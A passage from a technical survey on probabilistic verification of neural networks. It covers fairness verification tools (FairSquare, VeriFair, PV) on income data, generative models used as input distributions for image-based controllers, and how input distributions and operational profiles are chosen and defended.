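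Without further constraints, the solver may return useless boxes, such as a single point or a box far out in the tail of the distribution. Ideally, it would return the most probable box, but SMT solvers can't optimize over integrals of normal densities. FairSquare therefore replaces each normal density with a step function made of five flat pieces. The area under a step function between two limits is a simple arithmetic expression, which the solver can handle. FairSquare requires this area to exceed a minimum along every side of the box, and lowers the minimum when no box qualifies.

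The step functions only guide the search, because FairSquare computes the probability of each box from the true normal distributions. FairSquare also stretches each box as far as the region allows. In tests on two programs, FairSquare without either technique never brought the bounds on the ratio within the range from 0.01 to 4.

Like PV, FairSquare is complete in principle, as long as the ratio differs from the required value. The boxes also serve as a certificate. As Albarghouthi and colleagues noted in 2016, an outside party can check that each box lies in the right region and add up the probabilities without trusting the tool that found the boxes.

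### The same programs under three population models

To test FairSquare, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained programs on Adult, a widely used income dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated a prediction of high income as a decision to offer a high salary, and required women to receive these offers at more than 0.85 times the rate for men.

The test covered 13 programs. Four were decision trees, which branch on a series of yes/no questions, and four were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Three were neural networks with two or three inputs and one or two hidden units, and the remaining two were modified programs. The test paired each program with three population models based on the same data. In the first, all attributes are independent. The second is a Bayesian network that allows correlations, and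 the third is the same network with the added rule that nobody has more years of education than years of age.

FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. All 11 problems it solved under the independent model were fair. Under the two correlated models, it proved 10 fair and 11 unfair. None of the decision trees uses the sex attribute, yet three of them were unfair under both correlated models.

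Albarghouthi and colleagues call the independent model a trivial case. If sex is independent of every other attribute and the program doesn't read it, men and women have the same distribution of inputs, so the ratio is exactly 1 for any such program. This argument doesn't cover programs that read sex directly, since a rule that approves only men is unfair under any population model. At least one of the SVMs reads sex, but it gives sex a weight of only 0.0003, too small to affect the verdict.

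The published code for the third model shows where the unfairness comes from. Average age and education are nearly the same for women and men, but capital gain has a mean of $568 and a standard deviation of about $4,900 for women, compared with $1,329 and about $8,300 for men. A program that approves everyone with a capital gain above $7,000 would approve 9.6% of women and 24.8% of men, a ratio of 0.39. Under the independent model, both sexes share one distribution of capital gains, so the ratio for the same program would be 1. The two neural networks that take only age and education as inputs were fair under all three models, which is consistent with this explanation.

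The normal curves describe capital gains poorly, however. They give negative gains to about 45% of women and 44% of men, although the model has a separate variable for capital losses. The 11 proofs of unfairness are correct for this artificial population, but they are much weaker evidence about real employees.

The two modified programs favour women. The decision tree reverses 15% of its low-salary decisions for women, and the SVM uses a more lenient threshold for them. Both programs were fair under all three population models, while the unmodified versions failed under both correlated ones. Accuracy on the training data fell from 79% to 76% for the tree and from 79% to 78% for the SVM.

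### VeriFair: sampling people

VeriFair, a tool by Bastani and colleagues, uses random sampling instead of searching for boxes. It draws people from the population model, runs the program on them, and estimates the approval rate in each group. It stops once the ratio of these rates is clearly above or below the required value.

VeriFair allows for this repeated checking by using an adaptive concentration inequality, whose error margin is valid at all sample sizes at once. It calculates a margin for the ratio from the margins for the two approval rates.

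FairSquare is sound, at least in exact arithmetic, while VeriFair is only probably sound. In the tests, Bastani and colleagues set the probability of a wrong verdict to one in ten billion. VeriFair's advantage is that it only needs to run the program and the population model, so their complexity doesn't matter. It can also work without a population model by monitoring real applicants as they arrive, though an unfair program might then be in use for some time before VeriFair detects the problem.

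VeriFair solved all 39 problems, each in less than 200 seconds. FairSquare solved 35 on the same computer, three more than in the original test. VeriFair was faster on 30 of the 39, including all the largest, but it could be much slower on easy ones. For one decision tree under the independent model, VeriFair took 120 seconds and FairSquare took four. VeriFair spent most of that time running the tree in Python, and a C++ version took 0.4 seconds.

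| Population model | FairSquare, original test: fair | Unfair | Unsolved | VeriFair: fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | 11 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Bayesian network with education rule | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

In VeriFair's results, seven of the 13 programs are fair under the independent model and unfair under both correlated ones. The education rule does not change any verdict.

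Bastani and colleagues also tested a much larger system, which classifies sketches. They required equal opportunity, a version of demographic parity that counts only qualified people. Here the qualified inputs are drawings of dogs, and the classifier must recognize dog drawings from other countries at least 0.85 times as often as those from the United States. The population model consists of two neural networks, one for each group, trained to produce dog drawings. The classifier and the population model together have about 16 million parameters, compared with 37 for the largest neural-network problem in the FairSquare tests.

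VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and about ten minutes to find the classifier unfair, with an error probability of one in ten billion. The true ratio was about 0.59. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the required ratio to 0.60, the test took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had not finished after 96 hours.

### Faster proofs and impossible people

PV, the branch-and-bound tool described earlier, can bound the same four probabilities with far less computation because it doesn't need an SMT solver. Boetius and colleagues compared it with FairSquare on the three neural networks, leaving out the decision trees and SVMs. They checked demographic parity and a version of it restricted to people aged 18 or over. This gave the 18 fairness problems that they also used to compare PV's cutting rules.

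PV proved all 18 problems fair, four more than FairSquare solved within 15 minutes. On the problems that both tools solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 for FairSquare, and the longest times were 17 and 657 seconds. VeriFair had reached the same verdicts on the nine demographic parity problems, but PV's verdicts are free of sampling error. For the largest network under the two correlated models, PV took 4 and 5 seconds and VeriFair took 88 and 111, though on different computers.

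Boetius and colleagues then noticed that the population models give positive probability to impossible people, such as those with a negative age. They repeated the test with each distribution cut off at realistic limits. Under both correlated models, the verdict on the network that reads capital gain as well as age and education changed from fair to unfair, although the network and the intended population were the same.

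PV proved the network fair with certainty, and VeriFair did so with an error probability of one in ten billion. Both verdicts were correct for the population model used, but neither held once Boetius and colleagues removed impossible people from that model. For this network, the result depended much more on the shape of the model's normal curves than on whether the method was certain or almost certain.

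Realistic limits made most of the problems faster to solve. The exception was the adults-only requirement under the third population model. For the same network, PV solved it in 56 seconds without the limits but had not decided it after 15 minutes with them. Boetius and colleagues suspect that the decision boundary is complicated in an area that the realistic model makes more probable.

### Census data with up to eight attributes

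Boetius and colleagues also built a harder set of problems, MiniACSIncome. It uses ACSIncome, a dataset drawn from US census data that Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt introduced in 2021 to replace Adult in fairness research. The task is again to predict an income above $50,000. Boetius and colleagues sampled about 100,000 people from the 2018 data for all states and fitted a Bayesian network to eight of their attributes. They then trained a series of neural networks, each with ten hidden units and one more input attribute than the last.

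| Inputs | Attribute added | Possible combinations | PV's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sex | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | Class of worker | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | Education | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | Weekly working hours | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | Marital status | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | Race | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | Relationship | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | Age | 2.4 billion | over 1 hour |

PV solved seven of the eight problems within the one-hour limit. All the attributes are discrete, so one could instead run the network on every combination of their values. This is faster than PV with up to three attributes, but PV scales much better. From four attributes to seven, the number of combinations grows about 800-fold, while PV's time grows sixfold.

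All seven networks were unfair. In an extreme case, the network that reads only sex predicts a high income for every man and no woman. More accurate predictions would not necessarily make the networks fair. In the test data, about 28% of women and 44% of men earn more than $50,000, so even a perfect predictor would have a female-to-male ratio of about 0.64 and fail the 80% rule. Demographic parity requires similar rates of favourable decisions across groups, so a network that accurately reproduces this income gap will violate it.

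Boetius and colleagues also trained larger networks for the version with four attributes, up to 10,000 units wide or ten layers deep. PV's running time hardly depended on network size. The larger networks were no more accurate, which may mean that their decision boundaries were no more complicated. Of the 20 networks with four attributes, PV proved two fair and 18 unfair, although all 20 had an accuracy of 74% or 75%.

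From the two fair networks' precision and recall on the test data, we can work out how often each predicts a high income for women and for men. The ratios between these rates are about 0.60 and 0.67, so both networks would fail the 80% rule. Either the required ratio in this test was lower than 0.8, or the fitted Bayesian network understates the difference between women and men. Boetius and colleagues report that the Bayesian network matches the distribution of each attribute and the correlations between attributes reasonably well, but that may not be accurate enough for a ratio near the required value.

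They also warn against copying their procedure in a real audit, because they fitted the population model to the data they used to train the networks. They recommend that experts in the field construct the model, and suggest that an auditor could deliberately choose an unfavourable one. In 2016, Albarghouthi and colleagues imagined a government agency publishing an official population model, perhaps based on census data, against which every organization would have to test its programs. That would stop companies from choosing a population model that favours their programs, but the official model could still be wrong.

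### Other formulations and other kinds of fairness

FairSquare's weighted volume is closely related to weighted model integration, a general problem in automated reasoning. Given a logical formula over true/false and numerical variables and a weight function, such as a probability density, the task is to find the total weight of all solutions by summing over the true/false variables and integrating over the numerical ones. A ReLU network can be written as such a formula because it is linear within each activation pattern. One approach splits the formula into polytopes and integrates a piecewise polynomial density exactly over each of them.

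In 2024, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani proposed weighted model integration as a single framework for probabilistic verification, including fairness. This is attractive because one formula can include the network, the population model and the requirement. But Boetius and colleagues note that the proposal comes without code or running times, so nobody can yet compare it with PV. A 2023 method by Borca-Tasciuc, Guo, Bak and Skiena divides the input space into polytopes by computing the sets of outputs that a network can reach. It resembles StarV's approach and is likely to have the same difficulty with large numbers of linear pieces.

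The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers the same three approaches to group fairness: numerical integration as in FairSquare, adaptive sampling as in VeriFair, and branch and bound as in PV. It also covers individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar decisions. If this requirement is stated as a probability over random pairs of similar people, it also needs a population model.

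A stricter version requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as sex or race, never changes the decision. A network either meets this requirement or doesn't, so ordinary verification methods apply and no population model is needed. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) introduces PyFair, which searches for violations of individual fairness one execution path at a time. Finding none usually doesn't prove that the network is fair, but it can if PyFair has explored every path.

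Boetius and colleagues consider the strict version insufficient because any network that doesn't read the protected attribute satisfies it automatically. For example, the decision trees in the FairSquare test all pass, including the three that fail demographic parity under the correlated models.

Causal definitions of fairness can also disagree with demographic parity. Bastani and colleagues tested one that forbids sex from affecting the decision directly but allows an effect through an attribute considered relevant to the job, here education. Under the third population model, VeriFair found the largest decision tree, SVM and neural network fair by this definition, although the tree and the SVM fail demographic parity under that population model.

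## Generative models as the input distribution

An engineer can write down a population model for applicants with eight attributes, but not for photographs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using images of only 8 by 16 grey pixels. With 256 grey levels, there are about 10^308 such images, and nearly all of them look like static. Images that a camera would produce make up almost none of the box of all possible pixel values, so a violation rate over that box mostly describes how the network handles noise. A small box around one photograph excludes the static, but it also excludes photographs of the runway with different lighting or skid marks.

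VeriFair's test with dog drawings avoided this problem by using neural networks as the population model. VeriFair only sampled from these networks, but a verifier can also analyse them.

### Joining a generator to the network

A generator G turns a short list of random numbers, called latent variables, into an image. Its designer chooses the distribution of the latent variables, usually independent normal or uniform, so nobody has to estimate it. Most generators in verification studies come from generative adversarial networks (GANs) or variational autoencoders (VAEs). In a GAN, the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image into latent variables and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. After training, the decoder works as a generator on its own.

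If N is the network under test, we feed the output of G into N and treat the pair as one network. With z for the latent variables and W for the set of latent values where N(G(z)) violates the property, the violation probability is

P(violation) = ∫_W p(z) dz

When a generator G feeds its output into the network N, the joined network takes G's latent variables as input instead of pixels. If G and N are both ReLU networks, the joined network is too, so the earlier methods apply to it. The linear layer that Boetius and colleagues put in front of a network to handle correlated inputs is a very simple generator.

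For example, let u be one standard normal latent variable, and let the generator copy it into both inputs of the example network. The output is 2 × ReLU(u), which exceeds 1 when u exceeds 0.5, so the violation probability is 1 − Φ(0.5), or 30.9%. With independent inputs, the probability was 34.1%. Each input has the same distribution in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the inputs depend on each other. In an image, the dependence between pixels is most of what distinguishes a runway from static.

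### The taxiing aircraft

The controller in the study by Katz and colleagues estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from a wing camera, then computes a steering angle from the two estimates. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator is a conditional GAN, so it receives the position and heading as inputs along with the latent variables. The two latent variables, each uniform between −1 and 1, are meant to capture what differs between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

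The first generator was a convolutional network, which most verifiers of the time could not handle. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate its images. Joining this network to the controller produces a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search found the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all latent values, and from these they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. They showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing away from the centreline.

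This yes/no proof covers every latent value in the analysed range, but that range is smaller than the one used in training. Katz and colleagues limited both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 because values near the edge of the training range often produced images with visible flaws. The resulting square holds 64% of the generator's distribution, so an upper bound on the violation probability has to include the 36% outside it, as with PROVEN's box.

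Katz and colleagues checked the generator by searching for the closest generated image to each training image, at the same position and heading. In the worst case, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off. They also trained a ReLU generator directly against the discriminator, and it did worse. It had mode collapse, in which a generator produces only some of the kinds of image in its training data, and it drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes. The check is useful for comparing generators, but it used training images, so it doesn't measure how well a generator covers new ones.

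### Clothing and drones

Normally distributed latent variables are unbounded, but verifiers need a bounded region. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, therefore restrict each latent variable to within c standard deviations of zero. They write that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single variable. With c = 3, proving the property over this region would limit the probability that a generated input violates it to about 0.5% for two latent variables, but only to 75% for 512.

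Their main test checked 20 properties of a small network that classifies images of clothing. One property was that if the network's answer is "sneaker", then "sandal" scores higher than "shirt". They ran four falsifiers, which only search for violations, and three verifiers five times on each property, with and without a generator. The generator was a VAE decoder with two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 units, small enough for all the tools to handle.

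The violating images that the falsifiers found looked like random noise without the generator, but with it most of them somewhat resembled boots, trousers or sandals. The most successful falsifier found 85 violating images without the generator and 71 with it. One verifier, nnenum, proved 25 problems with the generator, whereas no verifier proved any without it. There were only 20 properties, so the 25 must include repeated runs and may be just five properties proved five times each. These proofs cover only the images that a generator with two inputs and 24 hidden units can produce, which are a tiny part of the variety in real clothing.

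Toledo and colleagues also scored how realistic the violating images were by measuring how similar each one was to its reconstruction by a larger VAE. The median score was below 0.1 without the generator and above 0.6 with it. However, the generated images tended to score higher than real test images, so the score is probably high for smooth, simple images as well as realistic ones.

The second test used DroNet, a drone controller with more than 475,000 units that takes images of 200 by 200 pixels as input. The verifiers could not handle a network of this size, so Toledo and colleagues ran only a falsifier. It found violations of all ten properties without a generator, six with a VAE and two with a GAN. So for at least four properties, the search's success depended on the choice of generator, even though both generators were trained on the same data.

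### Guaranteed probabilities along a line

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, compute guaranteed bounds on a probability, but only along a line in the latent space. They encode two photographs, such as a face and its mirror image, and connect the two sets of latent values with a straight line. The decoder turns points along this line into images that change gradually, and in the face example the head appears to turn. The bounds are on the fraction of the line for which a second network still detects the same attributes, such as "bald" or "young".

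Their tool, ApproxLine, follows the line through the network layer by layer. A ReLU layer bends a line only where a unit switches on or off, so the tool splits the line there into straight segments and weights each by its share of the original line. Good generators produce very many segments, so the tool replaces each run of short neighbouring segments with a box that has their total weight. It then uses interval arithmetic for the boxes and exact arithmetic for the remaining segments.

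We can try this on the example network, with a line from (−1, 2) to (2, −1). The first unit switches on a third of the way along, and the second switches off after two thirds. On the middle third, y is exactly 1, which is allowed. It is above 1 on the rest of the line, so the violation probability is 2/3. If we merge the last two thirds into one box after the ReLU layer, we know only that y lies between 0 and 3 in that box, so the bounds on the violation probability are 1/3 and 1.

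Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on a decoder and an attribute detector with nearly 100,000 units in total. For 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, the average gap between the bounds was below 0.002, and the analysis took less than 30 seconds. Sampling often reached the one-minute limit before its 99.99% confidence interval was as narrow as ApproxLine's bounds, and exact tracking often ran out of memory. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) says that ApproxLine uses boxes and probabilities because exact tracking is computationally demanding.

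Methods that enclose all the images in one convex set could not prove anything, because such a set also contains the average of any two images in it, and the average of a face and its mirror image is a blur of two overlapping heads. Mirman and colleagues conclude that PROVEN would give a lower bound of zero on these problems, since it relies on such sets.

When they added a moustache to one face, 30 of the detector's 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line. "No beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. These bounds are tight, but they describe one chosen change to one face. A line has probability zero under a normal distribution over 32 latent variables, so the result doesn't measure how often the detector fails on the generator's faces. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version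 of the tool, called GenProve.

Related studies use other parts of the latent space. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a conditional VAE on pairs of an image and an altered version of it. A ball in the latent space defines the allowed alterations, and truncating the normal distribution to that ball gives a distribution over them. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) represents changes to an image as directions in latent space, which works if the directions are independent and the images change continuously along them. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, verify the probabilistic model itself instead of using it to test another network. According to Mirman and colleagues, that method gives only upper bounds on the violation probability, and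 for networks orders of magnitude smaller.

### Emergency braking and newer generators

The taxiing study had to simplify its camera images heavily. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the original images had 200 by 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 values, and were shrunk to 128 values. Later studies consider driving. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) join a VAE decoder to a driving controller and verify the two together over polytopes in latent space.

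*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) replaced the GAN with a small "world model" that generates an image from the car's state and a few latent variables representing physical conditions such as lighting. The model uses only layer types that standard verifiers can bound.

The test case is a car that uses simulated camera images of 32 by 32 pixels and must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The table shows the results for a grid of 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of starting distances and speeds.

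| Generator | Verification method | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all of the undecided cells in the last row are ones Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. The share of cells with a failure, about 35%, is not the probability of a crash. It may overstate even the violation rate, because a cell counts as a failure if only one of its states leads to a failure.

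They also compared the generators' output with simulated camera images not used for training. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the grey GAN scored 0.449 and a world model for grey images scored 0.713. For colour images, a GAN scored 0.489 and the world model 0.823, although the GAN had about 130 times as many parameters. The grey GAN, whose images resemble the camera's least by this measure, is the only generator with a complete result in the table.

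The perception network also had to be simplified, so in the colour test a convolutional network estimates the distance to the obstacle instead of the original benchmark's attention network. In about ten GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells with a convolutional network and only 10 with the full-sized attention network. But the attention network's average error was 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the convolutional one. Diffusion models, which generate many of today's most realistic images, would make the joined network much larger, because they usually run a big network many times for each image.

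Physical latent variables would also make it easier to compute a probability, because an engineer can find out how often a road is dark but not how often the first latent variable of a GAN exceeds 0.5. Akinwande and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the conditions. Their analysis lets the conditions change freely from one image to the next, 20 times a second, which is a cautious assumption for a proof. A probability calculation would need a model of how slowly lighting changes, since a car that misjudges one dark image will probably misjudge the next.

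### Images that the generator gets wrong

All these guarantees apply only to generated images. Suppose that 1% of real images show a wet runway, that the generator never produces such an image, and that the controller fails on every one. A verifier could then correctly compute a violation probability of zero for the generator, while the true probability is at least 1%. The result would not reveal this gap, because no latent value produces a wet runway.

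Implausible images are easier to notice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests looking at each violating image to decide whether the tested network or the generator is at fault. If the generator is at fault, more training data of that kind may help. This check misses implausible images on which the network is safe, and these distort the computed violation probability. If they make up a fifth of the generator's output and the rest is realistic, the computed probability is a fifth too low.

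The images from a generator with four inputs form a four-dimensional surface in the space of all images. A little sensor noise is enough to move a real image off that surface, so, strictly speaking, the guarantee may cover no real images. In that case, the total variation distance between the generated and real distributions, a standard bound on the error from using the wrong distribution, is at its maximum of 1 and gives no information.

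Another approach is to use a density model to decide which images are plausible. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a VAE to check the test images that three tools generated for eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. They counted an image as invalid if the VAE gave it a score below a threshold chosen to separate the digits from unrelated pictures such as clothing. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, and for one tool all of them were.

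The percentage of images rejected depends heavily on the density model. For one tool and four handwriting networks, the VAE rejected from under 1% to 46% of the images, depending on the network, while another density model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of them. Dola and colleagues also used the VAE to guide one of the tools towards plausible images. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwriting and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, with validity measured by the same VAE. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) adds that this kind of testing finds more meaningful faults but still can't guarantee safety.

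A VAE trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, as Nalisnick and others describe in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Dola and colleagues chose their datasets to avoid this problem. A high density does not mean that an image is typical. If an image consists of 784 independent standard normal values, the density is highest when every value is zero. That image has about 10^170 times the density of a typical random draw, but in practice no draw will look like it.

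*VeriFlow* (2024) restricts verification to images above a chosen density. It uses a flow, an invertible generator whose density can be calculated for any image. In its tests on digits, two verifiers finished within seconds. Because a flow is invertible, it needs as many latent variables as there are pixels, so it avoids the thin-surface problem but loses the advantage of having few inputs. The high-density region may also contain images unlike the training data.

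### Measuring what the generator covers

One response to these problems is to enlarge the set of latent values. This is safe for a yes/no proof because it can only add images. However, it also adds more implausible images, which is why Katz and colleagues made their set smaller. When Toledo and colleagues increased the limit on each latent variable from 0.25 to 1.25 standard deviations, the number of violating images rose from 25 to 95. Enlarging the set also doesn't help with mode collapse if no latent value produces the missing images.

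Another response is to verify a margin around the generated images and measure how many real images fall inside it. Suppose a verifier proves the property for every image within a distance r of some generated image. A real image can then violate the property only if it is farther than r from every generated image. Suppose we also take 10,000 independent images from actual use, none of which were used to build the generator, and find the closest generated image to each. If all the distances are at most r, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of real images are outside the margin, and therefore that the violation probability is at most 0.03%. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work.

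However, we could get the same bound without a generator by running the network on the 10,000 images and checking the property directly. The generator is useful for testing many networks or properties, because the distances don't depend on the network, so we need to measure them only once for a given r. It is also useful in a control loop, where each steering or braking decision changes which images come next, so recorded images can't show which images a new controller would receive.

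In a control loop, though, small probabilities add up. One run of the emergency braking test lasts up to 238 steps, with a new image at each. If each image has a 0.03% chance of being outside the margin, the chance that at least one is outside could be as high as 7%.

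## Where an input distribution comes from and how it is defended

Every violation probability depends on the choice of input distribution. In most of the studies described so far, researchers chose the distribution for convenience. StarV's normal distributions, for instance, evidently came from the limits of the ACAS Xu boxes. A convenient distribution is reasonable for comparing tools, because every tool is tested on the same problem whether or not real inputs follow that distribution. But anyone who wants to use the result as a failure probability has to defend the distribution with evidence, which can come from the physics of the sensor, recorded use, or a model of the system in operation.

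### Uniform in which variable?

Which distribution is uniform depends on the variables used to describe the input region, so a uniform distribution is not as neutral as it looks. Suppose we know only that another aircraft is within a distance R. If its distance is uniform between 0 and R, half of the cases lie within R/2. If its position is uniform over the disc of radius R, a quarter do, because the inner disc has a quarter of the area. If a network gives bad advice exactly when the other aircraft is within R/10, the violation probability is 10% with a uniform distance and 1% with a uniform position.

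The ACAS Xu networks take the other aircraft's distance and bearing as inputs, so sampling these uniformly concentrates the simulated positions near the aircraft using the network. This effect is small if the input box covers a narrow range of distances. The box for property 2 covers only about 56,000 to 61,000 feet, and sampling positions uniformly over that area would make the farthest distance just 9% more likely than the nearest.

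If x has density p(x) and we describe the same inputs by t = g(x), where g is increasing or decreasing, then t has density p(x)/|g′(x)|. Both densities can be constant only if g just shifts and rescales x. Speed and arrival time are not related this way, so they cannot both be uniform. For example, an aircraft 6 kilometres away with a closing speed between 100 and 300 metres per second arrives in 20 to 60 seconds. The probability that it arrives within 30 seconds is one half if the speed is uniform, but one quarter if the time is uniform.

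The usual argument for a uniform distribution is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer any of them. The best-known objection, published by Joseph Bertrand in 1889, is that the result depends on which quantity is taken to be uniform. His example is the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The chord is longer exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. The probability is 1/2 if the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/4 if the midpoint is uniform over the disc, and 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen uniformly and independently on the circle.

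The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer is 1/2 if someone throws long straws at the circle from far away, since the result then can't depend on the circle's exact size or position. Throwing straws determines the answer because it is a physical process that produces the chords. An input distribution needs similar support from the process that produces the inputs.

### Noise with a known cause

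For sensor noise, physics often supplies such a process. A digital camera counts the photons that reach each pixel. If photons arrive independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A count that averages 10,000 photons therefore varies by about 1%, and one that averages 100 varies by about 10%. Heat in the electronics adds noise that is approximately normally distributed, because it is the sum of many small independent effects. An engineer can check this model by photographing an unchanging scene many times. In a street at night, some pixels are far brighter than others, so the check would probably rule out a model with equal noise in every pixel.

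This kind of evidence supports a distribution of noise around a given scene, but physics is rarely enough to determine how often the camera will face that scene.

### Operational profiles

In software engineering, an operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories popularised the idea in a 1993 article on software reliability. Suppose 80% of a car's driving is in daylight, 18% on dry nights and 2% on rainy nights, and its vision network fails on 0.1% of images in daylight, 0.5% on dry nights and 10% on rainy nights. The overall failure probability is 0.08% + 0.09% + 0.20% = 0.37%, and more than half of it comes from the rainy nights.

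Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same sum to classifiers, with many small cells instead of three conditions:

P(misclassification) = Σ (probability of cell i) × (failure rate in cell i)

Zhao and colleagues' main example uses data from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a unit square with one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into cells 0.004 wide, each of which should have a single correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. To estimate how probable each cell is, they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps. They then draw random points inside each cell and count the misclassifications.

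| Data | Error on test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens example, weighting raises the failure rate by almost two thirds because the data are densest near the middle of the square, where the two classes meet and most errors occur. In the sparse synthetic set, the profile is nearly flat, so weighting changes little. For MNIST, weighting cuts the rate to about a third. The image results are rougher because the cells are regions of a VAE's latent space and Zhao and colleagues tested only the most probable ones.

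The test errors suggest that the method can underestimate the probability of a misclassification. Zhao and colleagues assume that the data are a random sample of future inputs. If so, the error on a separate test set also estimates this probability, yet in the Siemens example it is almost four times the weighted figure. One likely cause is that the method treats the network's most frequent answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so a cell where the network gives the same wrong answer throughout counts as free of errors.

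The reported 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% is also too tight. It relies on the errors in all 62,500 cells being independent, but the density estimate smooths the data over a distance of 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells share most of their error. Correlation can multiply the standard deviation of the summed error by at most √62,500 = 250. If the published spread of 0.000004 is a standard deviation, the only reading that fits the bound, then even a factor of 250 would raise the bound to only 0.7%, so most of the gap from the test error must have another cause.

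Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the random-sample assumption often fails in practice, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of every class. The method can work without this assumption, because estimating the profile requires only unlabelled inputs. An engineer can take these from the logs of an earlier system or from simulations, and save the expensive labels for measuring failure rates.

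*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), a companion paper by the same group, argues that testing without the profile wastes effort on failures that would almost never occur in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. It also derives the classifier's permitted failure rate from a target for the whole vehicle, such as being at least as safe as a human or a system without machine learning.

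### A controller changes the inputs it meets

In a control loop, each input depends on the controller's last action, so records of past use can't show which inputs a new controller would meet. Population models in fairness verification avoid this problem if applicants don't change in response to the decisions.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet, in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They divide the taxiway into five strips and the heading into three ranges. Using 11,108 images, they measure how often the network reports each strip and heading range when a different one is correct.

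| True position | Images | Network reports the right position |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% |

The network is right for 62% of all images, but that average depends on how many images come from each strip. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the good result at the centre to training mostly on aircraft that follow the centreline.

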